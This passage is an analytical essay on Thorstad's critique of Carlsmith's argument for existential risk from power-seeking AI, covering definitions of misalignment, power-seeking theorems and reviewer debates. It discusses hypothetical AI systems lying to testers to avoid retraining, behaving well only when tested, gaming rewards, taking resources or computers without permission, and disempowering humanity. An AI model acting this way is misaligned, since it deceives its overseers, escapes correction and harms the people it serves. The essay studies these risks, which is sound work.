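An AI system can seek power its designers didn't intend it to have without seeking very much of it. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk fails here, because its defenders give reasons to think that power would be useful to AI systems, but their conclusion is about systems that seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith can reply that two of his later premises are about how much harm the power-seeking does. The strength of this reply depends on his reasons for believing those premises.

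### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad starts from a 2012 definition of instrumental convergence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that some things would help an agent reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad thinks this runs together two separate claims, and that the argument for existential risk needs a third:

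- Goal Realization: some things, such as resources or survival, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

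His example is robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is about how useful something is for a goal, but an agent has several goals at once, and what it does depends on how it trades them off.

Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing something from pursuing it to an extreme. Most people want some money, but far fewer would take a great deal of it at other people's expense, and almost nobody tries to gain permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find ruling the world unappealing.

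Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He thinks ethical constraints are part of why most people don't spend their lives pursuing power, though he adds that human power-seeking is dangerous enough even with those constraints. So he and Thorstad disagree less about people than about whether an AI system would have scruples like Thorstad's. If it did, a safe opportunity to take control wouldn't be enough to make it try.

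### How misaligned is misaligned enough?

The usual reason to expect AI systems to lack these scruples is that developers will get the systems' objectives wrong. Thorstad reconstructs this as an argument with two premises, that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents and that misaligned agents would likely pursue things like power to a catastrophic degree. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit follows if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises.

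Thorstad's system that likes green tea slightly too much shows why this is a problem. It wouldn't be surprising if every advanced AI system were misaligned to that extent, but this gives us no reason to think that any of them would disempower humanity. If the argument is going to work, it needs a stronger kind of misalignment, and Thorstad suggests two:

- Catastrophic underweighting: the agent considers some types of human disempowerment significantly less bad than it should.
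- Rapid swamping: the agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it could outweigh how bad it considers human disempowerment.

Let *d* be how bad the agent considers disempowerment, *d*\* how bad it ought to consider it, and *g* the value it places on the most it could feasibly achieve of its goal. Catastrophic underweighting means that *d* is much smaller than *d*\*, and rapid swamping means that *g* is larger than *d*. Suppose *d*\* is 1,000. An agent with *d* = 100 and *g* = 10 underweights disempowerment badly, but could not gain enough from it to make it worthwhile. An agent with *d* = 1,000 and *g* = 5,000 is exactly as averse to disempowerment as it should be, but might still cause it because *g* is larger than *d*.

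Rapid swamping is therefore closer to what the argument needs, though it isn't quite enough either. The agent must also have a good chance of succeeding, and disempowering people must get it much more of what it wants than cooperating with them would. The numbers also depend on the agent weighing everything on a single scale, which Carlsmith doesn't assume.

Whether a small error in an agent's values stays small depends partly on whether the value of its goal levels off. Suppose the green tea system counts each cup as one unit of value and the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a trillion units. If it could take control and make a billion people drink ten cups a day, it would make up the loss in 100 days. If it valued only the first billion cups, it would never make up the loss. So the system could be harmless or extremely dangerous while overvaluing a single cup by the same amount.

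Thorstad considers three reasons to expect severe misalignment. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumors so it can run more trials. In a real but much simpler case, an agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Second, goals may generalize badly, as when an agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Third, misaligned goals may be hard to detect, since a system might have reasons to hide them.

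Thorstad accepts that these things will happen to some degree, but he doubts that they will lead to anything as severe as underweighting or swamping, especially in systems that understand language and morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it answered no and gave moral reasons.

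This is weak evidence about motives, because we would expect the same answer from a system that cared about people and from one that had merely learned which answers people like. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand what people want, and says that the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. He imagines agents trained to get bananas in an environment where they have to understand humans. They might learn exactly what we mean by aligned behavior, and behave that way whenever we rewarded them with bananas, while still caring mainly about bananas.

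Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that someone could argue that superintelligent agents would understand why disempowering humanity is wrong but not be moved by it. He says that anyone who claims this has to argue for it, and that showing that the agents' moral motivation would be imperfect isn't enough, since his own is imperfect too.

He is right that the examples with tomatoes and keys fall far short of this. They show that agents can end up with the wrong objectives, but not that those objectives would outweigh any concern the agents otherwise had for human control. But agents like these couldn't disempower anyone, so their behavior is very weak evidence of how a more capable system would decide whether to do so.

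### What the theorems add

Some researchers have tried to prove that artificial agents will seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as roughly how well the agent could do from there, on average, given uncertainty about its rewards:

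Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V\* is the total reward the agent would get by following the best plan from *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out what the agent already has, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

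Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. To count reward functions, they shuffle a set of rewards among the states. At least as many shuffles favor the state with more options as favor the one with fewer. They represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so it offers very few options, and most shuffles tend to favor avoiding it.

Thorstad objects that an agent might avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that it would go on to take resources from others. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. We could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.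 If we think a sophisticated agent wouldn't be drawn there, because all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we shouldn't put much weight on the number of states.

Thorstad's most important objection is that we learn little about the values an agent is likely to have by shuffling its values. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady cross the street and −100 to robbing her. If we swapped the numbers, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, the values an AI system is likely to have depend on how developers train it and what they select for, and the theorem leaves this out.

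This doesn't weaken Carlsmith's case much, since he cites this work only as a formal version of an argument he makes informally. But it means that support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has to come from facts about how people build AI systems, not just from the usefulness of power.

### Misaligned goals and misaligned behavior

Thorstad thinks much of what he says about misaligned goals should carry over to other definitions of misalignment, and he quotes two alongside Carlsmith's. The philosopher Leonard Dung calls a model aligned if its goals, values or objective function match the ones its designers want it to have, and misaligned otherwise. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective."

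These definitions give different results in some cases. Suppose a dictator builds a system to help him seize a neighboring country, and the system does exactly what he wants.

| Definition | What it applies to | Whose wishes count | The green tea system | The dictator's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's practical PS-misalignment | Behavior on the inputs a system receives, when faulty objectives cause it | The designers' | Misaligned only if it seeks power on one of those inputs | Not misaligned |
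| Dung's | Goals, values or objective function | The designers' | Misaligned | Not misaligned |
| Ngo and Bales's | Goals | Humans' in general | Misaligned, at least on Thorstad's reading | Misaligned |

The green tea system could operate for decades without seeking power, in which case it wouldn't count as practically PS-misaligned. So Thorstad's charge that misalignment is trivially common doesn't apply directly to the 2021 version of premise 3.

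Carlsmith's definition excludes harmless goals that never lead to power-seeking. However, a very similar charge does apply, because a single trivial attempt to gain power is enough to meet the definition. If the green tea system once took $40 of its owner's money to buy tea and hid the receipt, it would be practically PS-misaligned, but we would be hardly any closer to the disempowerment of humanity than when it merely liked tea too much.

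Goal-based definitions do have an advantage for prediction. If we could measure how a system weighs human disempowerment against its other goals, we could say something about what it would do in new situations. We might learn much less from knowing that it once tried to get money without permission, because the attempt could reflect either a strong desire for control or a minor quirk.

### Where the size of the harm comes in

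Carlsmith accepts that his definition includes harmless power-seeking and decides not to narrow it further. Premises 4 and 5 exclude the harmless cases, because premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage and premise 5 requires permanent disempowerment. If AI systems only bought tea without authorization, neither premise would be true. The argument therefore doesn't assume that a little power-seeking leads to catastrophe.

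Thorstad's objection is much stronger against the version of the argument in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. There, the claim that misaligned systems will seek power has no trillion-dollar threshold and doesn't require the power-seeking to have a high impact. The argument therefore relies on its next claim, that this power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity, for the whole step from a system that wants some power to a world that humans no longer control.

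Carlsmith's premises are also conditional. His 40% for premise 5 applies only to worlds where AI systems have already done the damage described in premise 4. In most such worlds, some systems would presumably be much more dangerous than the one that likes green tea. Thorstad states the premises as separate, unconditional claims, which makes premise 5 a prediction that humanity will be disempowered. Carlsmith thinks that prediction is probably false, since his 2021 figures for the first five premises multiply to about 5.4%.

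So when Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, Carlsmith can reply that he only needs it, or something like it, to have a reasonable chance of being true.

Suppose that humanity can be permanently disempowered in the way Carlsmith describes only if some deployed AI systems want power strongly enough to take it and keep it. His probabilities for premises 3, 4 and 5 multiply to about 10%, so he must think there is at least that large a chance of such systems being deployed, given that APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. If Thorstad persuaded someone that the chance was only 1%, their overall estimate could be no higher than 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.5%, which is a tenth of Carlsmith's 2021 estimate.

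Carlsmith's discussion of premise 5 does little to support the 10%. He mostly asks whether people would manage to correct the problem, and considers how quickly AI capabilities would grow, whether early failures would be alarming enough, and what AI systems could do to gain power or avoid detection. These are good questions, but they concern what would stop a system that sought a lot of power, not how many systems would seek that much. For the latter, he still relies mainly on instrumental convergence and the difficulty of controlling objectives, where Thorstad thinks the support is weak.

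But Carlsmith may not need any single system to want as much power as Thorstad suggests. Thorstad says the agents would have to be so unconcerned with the consequences that they'd accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in exchange for power, but premise 5 is about power-seeking in aggregate. If a thousand AI systems each took control of 0.1% of the world's resources, humans would have nothing left, though no system had tried to take over the world. Each might even prefer that humans stay in control, just as drivers who contribute to climate change don't want the planet to get warmer. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with climate change.

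Catastrophic Goal Pursuit could mean that many agents would each seek enough power to disempower humanity if that agent succeeded, as the comparison with people who seek global power suggests. Or it could mean that humanity would be disempowered if all of the agents succeeded together. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require the first reading, but the second is very close to what he needs.

The word "permanently" makes his task harder, though. People would presumably try to get their power back, and the thousand systems would have to prevent this, unless people had become too weak to try. Carlsmith says that systems that don't try to keep power are much less worrying, because people can notice the problem and correct it. So his answer to Thorstad only partly succeeds. He needs a substantial number of AI systems to keep their power despite organized human opposition, even though he doesn't need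 most of them to want to rule the world. That is a much stronger claim than that they seek power on one input, and he needs a separate argument for it.

### Whether people could keep up

Aschenbrenner (2021), a reviewer of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, made a similar objection in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, nearly five years before Thorstad's 2026 paper. He accepted the 40% for premise 3, but said the vast majority of it came from systems that were only "subtly misaligned". He thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible objectives and would probably win, so the systems that did take over would mostly be ones people didn't mind very much. His example is an AI that maximizes GDP, understands what GDP really is, and pays too little attention to opera.

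Carlsmith replied in the same document that if the first five premises were true, people would probably have wanted to stop what was happening and been unable to. He also questioned whether subtle misalignment would stay subtle. He thinks that very few sets of values would lead to good results if a powerful system pursued them to the extreme, and that GDP would stop tracking human welfare if something maximized GDP hard enough. He worries less about evil AI systems than about ones whose goals have nothing to do with what we care about.

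This is the closest Carlsmith comes to answering the green tea example, but it doesn't quite answer it. It is a good reply when a system's goals leave out something important, as GDP leaves out culture. But the green tea system might care about everything it should, including people's control over their own lives, and care about tea a bit too much. The reply also depends on systems pursuing their goals to the extreme, although Carlsmith tries elsewhere not to assume that AI systems are maximizers.

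Aschenbrenner's other main objection was that the world is already full of powerful agents with bad or selfish goals, and they keep each other in check. Amazon has a lot of power and isn't very aligned with humanity's overall objectives, but society more or less controls it. He expected the same of AI, because any misaligned APS system would face many other AI systems, including narrow ones built for tasks such as cyber defense.

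Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems helps us only if humans can still compete. He imagined a world run by powerful AI systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They might hold each other in check indefinitely, and humans would still be disempowered. Humans could remain competitive by building aligned APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which he thought would be great but might be too difficult. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as non-APS AI tools, better cybersecurity, control of computing power, existing military strength, or useful work from misaligned systems. He thought these would mostly be a temporary fix, if they worked at all, as long as AI systems kept getting more capable.

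The two disagreed in particular about whether people could use one AI system against another. Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell a system to fight a rival, for example by countering its hacking or disinformation. Carlsmith pointed out that if the first system was also misaligned, people would need to control its opportunities and incentives closely enough to get the behavior they wanted, which is almost the same problem as making it practically PS-aligned. People would also be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy so that it would win.

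Aschenbrenner also suggested using physical force to control computing power, for instance by having the US Navy intercept shipments or by firing missiles at data centers. Carlsmith agreed that controlling computing power could help, but said that training uses most of it, so an AI that had already been trained might be dangerous without a large share of the world's computers. People also might not be confident enough that something was wrong to take such drastic steps.

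Aschenbrenner doubted that so many different systems would all fail in the same way and work together to deceive people. Carlsmith didn't think they would need to work together. If nobody knew how to build aligned APS systems, everyone who built APS systems would build misaligned ones. He did expect complicated bargaining between humans and various AI systems, at least at first, and found this somewhat reassuring.

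How strongly AI systems must want power therefore depends on how well people can resist them. If humans remain competitive, even a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering them may have no realistic way to do it. If humans fall far behind, systems with much more modest aims could end up with most of the world's power and keep it because nobody can take it back. Thorstad's bank robbery example leaves this out, because a single successful robber doesn't change who controls the bank.

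Aschenbrenner gave premise 5 a probability of 20%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, and said that he was mostly counting disempowerment by severely misaligned systems. He put premise 6 at 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%, partly because he thought AI systems might turn out to have better values than humans. With Carlsmith's figures for the other premises, these figures give an overall risk of about 1.3%, or about 0.5% with Aschenbrenner's own 25% for premise 1. He kept Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 4, so he agreed with Carlsmith about how likely practically PS-misaligned systems were to cause a trillion dollars of damage, but thought they were much less likely to go on to cause an existential catastrophe.

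## The objection that judging only actual inputs is too lenient

Thorstad thinks Carlsmith's definition counts AI systems as misaligned too easily, but someone could also object that it counts them as aligned too easily. The definition considers only the inputs a system actually receives, so a system that would empty every bank in the country if it saw a safe way to do it is practically PS-aligned as long as it never sees one. This can seem too lenient, since we don't usually call someone honest just because they have never had a chance to steal.

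### Three ways to keep a system in line

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says developers could prevent misaligned power-seeking by controlling a system's objectives, capabilities or circumstances. Any of these methods, alone or combined, could make a system practically PS-aligned even if it would still take power under other conditions.

Controlling objectives is the most direct route, because a system whose objectives never gave it a reason to take power would be fully PS-aligned. Carlsmith expects this to be hard, partly because systems find ways to earn a reward without doing what their developers want, as the agent with the bucket over its head did. In a boat race, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another AI, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, moved its hand so that it only looked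 to the human as if it was grasping the object.

Even an accurate reward can produce the wrong objective, as with the AI that learned to look for the green arrow. Evolution selects for passing on genes, but it produced people who use birth control. In a simulation by Ackley and Littman, agents that evolved to hide from predators in trees became so attached to the trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave.

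Developers who can't get the objectives right might settle for ones that rarely give the system a reason to seek power. Besides short-term objectives, Carlsmith mentions ones that penalize large effects on the world, prohibit lying, give weight to legal and ethical constraints, or benefit less from extra resources. With these objectives, the system would seek power on fewer inputs, but still on some, and he thinks developers would have as much trouble instilling them as any other objective.

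Limiting a system's capabilities gives it more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what they give it, because a weak system would have trouble getting, keeping or using power. But a factory that changes its products needs robots that can adapt, and several narrow systems working together may behave much like one general system. A narrow system can also be dangerous if it is good at breaking into computers and copying itself.

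Controlling Bob the contractor's circumstances keeps him honest. Carlsmith divides circumstances into options and incentives. Denying Bob access to the bank account, or an AI system access to the internet, removes an option. Bob's incentives include his fee and the threat of punishment, and an AI's could include the expectation that people would catch it if it impersonated a human.

Suppose Bob, a contractor, would steal from the company that hired him if he were sure of getting away with it, but he finishes the job without getting a good opportunity. Under Carlsmith's definition, he is practically aligned with his employer, and so is a contractor who would never steal from anyone. The difference between them may not matter to the employer during the job, but it would matter a great deal if she left the bank password on a desk.

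Carlsmith mentions Yudkowsky's related idea that developers should build systems that never search for ways to kill them, rather than systems that search and find none. An AI that looked every morning for a safe way to take control but never found one would probably still be practically PS-aligned, since Carlsmith defines power-seeking as active efforts to gain or keep power. It's unclear whether merely considering a plan would count as such an effort.

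The definition is stricter for systems that lie, since misleading people about one's goals counts as power-seeking. If a tester asks an AI whether it would take control given the chance, and it falsely says no because the truth would get it retrained, it has already sought power in a misaligned way. A system like Bob can stay practically PS-aligned only if it answers such questions honestly or nobody asks them. Many of the systems that people find most worrying therefore don't count as practically PS-aligned, but one that behaves well simply because misbehaving wouldn't benefit it still does.

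### Stricter standards

Bob is not fully PS-aligned, because he could steal safely in some physically possible situation. A system cannot meet this standard just by being lucky or closely guarded.

An AI can still count as aligned only because it is weak, since Carlsmith judges it by the abilities it actually has. Suppose an AI would take over a power station if it thought of doing so and knew how, but no possible input would give it the idea or the knowledge. If it had no other tendency to seek power, it would be fully PS-aligned, even though a cleverer version of it would be dangerous.

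In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky proposes a standard that such a system would fail. He asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the result would be bad, he argues, they have written a program that in some sense wants to hurt them, and only its ignorance and weakness stop it. He thinks they should write a different program, even though no real AI will be omnipotent. An AI could pass this "omni test" by failing safely, for instance by stopping to ask its user what to do.

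Carlsmith avoids this standard because he doubts that there is generally a fact about what an all-powerful version of an agent would do. He doesn't think there is a single omnipotent version of himself, let alone of his mother's dog. Giving the dog a much better brain would presumably produce very different results from leaving its brain alone and granting its wishes. He prefers to ask what would happen after a particular change, such as a specific kind of retraining or an increase in computing resources.

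This is a good reason not to define alignment by the omni test, but the test can still be useful. If every way developers can think of to make an AI more capable would lead it to turn on them, they have learned something alarming about it, even if they can't say what an omnipotent version would be like.

Christiano instead calls an AI intent aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. An AI can want the same things as a person without being intent aligned with her. Suppose someone wants apples and builds an AI that also wants apples. If she decides she would prefer oranges, the AI will have no reason to switch. An intent-aligned AI would have a hypothesis about what she wants, and would switch to oranges once it worked out that she had changed her mind. It could get the hypothesis wrong and still be intent aligned.

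Carlsmith thinks intent alignment is a promising route to full alignment, but not a necessary one. A system could also be fully aligned if it shut down in a controlled way, or asked for guidance, whenever it received an input its designers hadn't planned for.

| Standard | What the system has to do | An AI like Bob, which never gets a good opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Practical PS-alignment | Not seek power in misaligned ways on any input it receives | Passes |
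| Full PS-alignment | Not do so on any physically possible input | Fails |
| Intent alignment | Try to do what a particular person wants | Arguably passes while it works, but would fail once stealing paid |
| Omni test | Stay safe even with unlimited knowledge and power | Fails |

### Would a stricter standard raise the estimate?

Replacing Carlsmith's lenient standard for alignment with a stricter one would make little difference to his estimate of the risk. Suppose he had written premise 3 in terms of full PS-alignment and given it 90% instead of 40%. Premise 4 would still require the systems people actually use to do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Its probability given premise 3 would be lower, because premise 3 would now include cases in which the systems never meet the inputs on which they would misbehave.

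Whenever the original pair of premises is true, the new pair is too, so the new pair must have a probability of at least 26%, the product of Carlsmith's original figures. With premise 3 at 90%, premise 4 would therefore be at least 0.26 / 0.90, or about 29%. The total could rise only through scenarios in which practically PS-aligned systems aren't much harder to build, but people release dangerous ones anyway. Carlsmith knows that his premises leave these scenarios out, and he doesn't think they make up close to half of the risk.

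Two reviewers who thought his estimate was much too low mostly had other reasons. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% or more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argued that Carlsmith hadn't corrected enough for the tendency of arguments with many steps to produce estimates that are too low. If we try to look reasonably uncertain about each step, we will give each one about 50%, so an argument with *n* steps will give a probability of around 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

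He thought the later steps should have had much higher probabilities. If the first few predictions in a long chain come true, whatever made them come true probably makes the rest more likely. He tested himself by quickly assigning probabilities to all six premises and got 69%, whereas he had got 77% with the three-premise version. He took the difference as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

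Soares also pointed out that survival can be split into steps just as easily. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone might assign these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make survival only 22.5% likely. He didn't endorse these numbers, but used them to show that the estimate may depend on which outcome we split into steps.

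Carlsmith replied that some claims do need several things to happen. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then hit by lightning while a shark eats them should be tiny, and we get it by multiplying. He thought even the simplest case for catastrophe had at least two parts, that people will build advanced AI and that everyone will die as a result. He also doubted that survival strictly needed all three of the conditions Soares listed. If the chance of meeting all three were 22.5%, and humanity were certain to survive with them and had a 50% chance otherwise, the chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or about 61%, rather than 22.5%.

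Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism. He was considering a higher probability for premise 5, because a world in which AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage may already be most of the way to disempowerment. Soares thought very few systems would be able to do that much damage but unable to kill everyone.

The other reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, estimated the risk at 30%, with 75% for premise 3, in *Review of Joseph Carlsmith, 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2022). He objected that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity might reach lasting safety rather than how it might avoid a catastrophe. In strategy board games, players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win, and Lifland wanted to know which positions of this kind humanity could reach with AI. One possibility was that the major developers would agree to slow down, use safer AI tools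 to stop anyone from building dangerous systems, and do a great deal of alignment research in the meantime.

He thought Carlsmith's version led readers to ask how likely a particular AI system was to disempower humanity. The harder question is how likely we are to reach a state in which no developer releases a system that does. With many developers, a very high probability of failure may be justified, but readers thinking of the easier question are unlikely to give one.

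Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important and said the report could have emphasized it more. But he thought focusing on "win states" in general was too broad, because good outcomes also depend on things outside the report's scope, such as whether people misuse aligned systems. Lifland answered that even if we only care about avoiding obvious catastrophes, we need to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

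The complaints about multiplication would apply just as well if Carlsmith had used full PS-alignment, or the omni test, in premise 3. Lifland's point about stability has more to do with the definition. Practical PS-alignment is a property of one system over its own lifetime. If every AI system were practically PS-aligned, but only because people watched them all carefully, we would be safe only as long as everyone kept watching. Full PS-alignment would remove the need to watch those systems, but somebody else could still build a worse one, whatever standard we used for individual systems.

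Soares imagined a laboratory noticing that its AI was drawing up plans to kill all humans, and retraining it until it seemed to stop. He expected this to remove only the signs that the laboratory's shallow tests could detect. Carlsmith thought people would react much more strongly if an AI literally wrote out such a plan, but he was less sure what they would do about subtler signs. Soares's argument bears on the definition because, however people react, developers can only check a system's behavior on inputs they have tried, while whether it is practically PS-aligned depends on inputs it hasn't received yet.

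### Why the inputs won't hold still

This would be a smaller problem if developers could test a system on every input it was going to receive, but those inputs depend partly on the system's own behavior. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to order bandages, and it does this so well that the managers raise its spending limit and let it negotiate with suppliers. By the end of the year, its good work has put it in situations that nobody tested it on. If it had worked hard in order to gain that authority, this might already count as misaligned power-seeking, but it needn't have had any such plan.

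Let *x*ₜ be the input a system receives at step *t* and *a*ₜ the action it takes in response. The next input, *x*ₜ₊₁, depends on what is happening in the world and on the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ. So the set of actual inputs, *D*, depends partly on the system's behavior, and developers who change that behavior will also change which inputs the system later receives.

Inputs can also make a system more capable. If Bob learned how to hack into bank accounts, he might consider plans that would never have occurred to him before. Carlsmith thinks this would be easier to prevent in AI systems if their weights stayed fixed after training. But people may want systems that learn as they work and remember what happened earlier, and it could be hard to predict what such a system will learn to do.

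A system with memory might respond safely to a request in its first week but seek power on the same request in its tenth, because of something it learned in between. We would therefore have to treat *B* as a set of whole histories rather than single messages. There are far more histories than messages, so testing can cover only a much smaller share of them.

Carlsmith treats changes that don't come through inputs, such as retraining, as a separate problem. He also sets aside the systems an AI builds. If an AI with good objectives makes a mistake and builds a second AI with bad ones, the first can still be fully aligned.

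A capable system might also be able to tell whether people are testing it. Carlsmith says practical PS-alignment is easier to ensure when the situations a system meets in use resemble those in which people have already seen it behave well. But people release a system so that it can affect the world more than it could in testing. If the system can notice that difference, its situation after release is new to it in at least one way, however realistic the tests were.

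Carlsmith cites a precedent from an account by Luke Muehlhauser. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and evolved, and he wanted to stop them from copying too quickly. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's copying speed in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop copying themselves there. Ofria then randomized the test's inputs to make it harder to recognize. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some got through the test and copied faster afterwards.

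These organisms didn't plan anything or understand what a test was, so the experiment is poor evidence about whether an APS system would deliberately deceive its testers. But it does show that a selection process that removes whatever fails a test can favor things that behave well only during the test, even without deliberate deception. Making the test harder to recognize may not solve this problem.

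Soares expected the move into the real world to be a very large change, and thought that making good behavior carry over would take much clever, time-consuming work. Carlsmith doubted that the move would happen all at once. He expected people to release systems in limited ways, see what went wrong, and reduce the systems' influence when necessary. He therefore thought it was misleading to picture a "big red deploy button" that people press with no idea what will happen.

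Gradual release would probably reveal many problems, especially ones that show up often and on a small scale. It would help much less against a system that behaved well until it had enough influence to do serious harm.

### Why Carlsmith keeps the definition

Still, Carlsmith holds that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. Humanity can't lose power to misaligned power-seeking that never happens, whatever the systems would have done in other circumstances. People also rely on each other's practical alignment. Many employees would probably steal in some physically possible situation, but most companies operate without knowing which employees would.

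But he doesn't recommend relying on it. He writes that developers whose systems aren't fully PS-aligned are trying to control powerful agents that would seize power given certain opportunities, which he calls "an extremely dangerous game". Precautions like the ones that keep Bob honest have to improve as fast as the systems do.

So practical PS-alignment is a reasonable standard for predicting whether AI systems will take power, but a poor one for deciding whether to release a particular system. Before release, nobody knows every input the system will receive, so the developers have to judge it by something they can examine, such as its objectives or its behavior across a wide range of tests. A system that would pass a stricter standard is safer to release because its safety depends less on whether the developers have correctly guessed what inputs it will receive.

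Carlsmith thinks people could use imperfectly aligned systems to make progress, for instance by asking practically PS-aligned ones to work out how to align the next generation. But those systems might not have a good enough plan either. The developers might then keep building more capable systems and asking those, until they had built one they could no longer control.

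## Whether power-seeking can be separated from planning and strategic awareness

Developers would not need the precautions that keep Bob honest if they could build a system that plans well, understands how power would help it, and never seeks power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith accepts that such a system is possible, though he doubts that developers would get one by default. He also says that this part of his argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead, partly because he defined planning and strategic awareness with power-seeking in mind.

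### A planner that ignores power

Carlsmith gives the example of another version of the AI that runs an electrical grid. It has all the abilities of an APS system and plans cleverly to send electricity only to town A. But it never considers plans that involve seeking power, so it would be fully PS-aligned, or very close to it, however bad it was for town B.

Carlsmith thinks training might produce systems like this. Developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they notice, and this may also discourage the reasoning that leads to it. A system could then learn to avoid such plans while keeping its other faults. He says it would be great news if this turned out to be easy.

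The difficulty is that the system can, by assumption, predict what would happen if it took over more computers, and it plans with the same model of the world. So whenever taking the computers would help town A, its planning has to ignore that fact, even though the system can recognize it. Carlsmith allows that developers might find this easy to select for, but says that "naively, it feels to me like a delicate dance."

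Suppose the grid system needs more computing power to forecast demand in a storm. We want it to think of buying some or asking another department for its idle servers, but not of using those servers without asking or logging in with a password that a contractor left in a shared file. These plans are very similar, and the search that finds the good ones could easily turn up the bad ones. If the system had learned only to avoid whatever looked like hacking, it might not count using the contractor's password as hacking.

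Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on Carlsmith's report, suggested a human parallel. People rarely consider murdering anyone, perhaps because others have successfully taught them not to. Carlsmith replies that murder hardly ever helps people get what they want, since they hate the idea and would face serious consequences, so it makes sense not to think about it. If murder regularly helped people get what they want, for example among sociopaths in a lawless place, he expects they would consider it much more often. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence of how quickly people would lose the habit of not considering it.

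It's also hard to tell whether a system ignores a plan or dislikes it. Carlsmith describes another grid system that would give any plan to seek power a very low score, and says the distinction is blurry. One way to tell them apart is to suggest the plan. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he imagines a sociopath who feels no guilt but has never thought of robbing his elderly neighbor, although it would be very profitable. If someone mentioned the neighbor's savings, he would presumably rob her, whereas someone with a conscience would not.

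This affects whether the grid system is practically PS-aligned, because a suggestion typed into it is an input. If the system would take the other department's servers as soon as an engineer mentioned them, that mention is a bad input. The system then stays practically PS-aligned only as long as nobody mentions them, and with enough users somebody probably will.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith says it is more worrying to rely on a system like the sociopath, which would seek power if it considered doing so. Our safety would then depend on a superintelligent AI continuing to make the mistake of overlooking that option. A system that would reject the option makes no mistake by overlooking it. For example, someone fetching coffee for a friend doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure the coffee arrives, and wouldn't do it if they thought of it.

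### What the definitions already assume

Carlsmith's instrumental convergence hypothesis rests on a prediction that a system planning toward a faulty objective will, by default, seek power whenever it can recognize that power would help. But he admits, "I've tried to build something like the validity of such predictions into my definitions".

He does this by counting a system as a planner only if we can predict its behavior by treating it as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view of agency in general, arguing in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent. By this standard, the grid system that ignores power is a slightly defective planner, because we would be wrong to predict that it will use the best available plan.

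Carlsmith still calls it an APS system, so he doesn't mean to rule it out by definition. But "planner" could mean two different things here:

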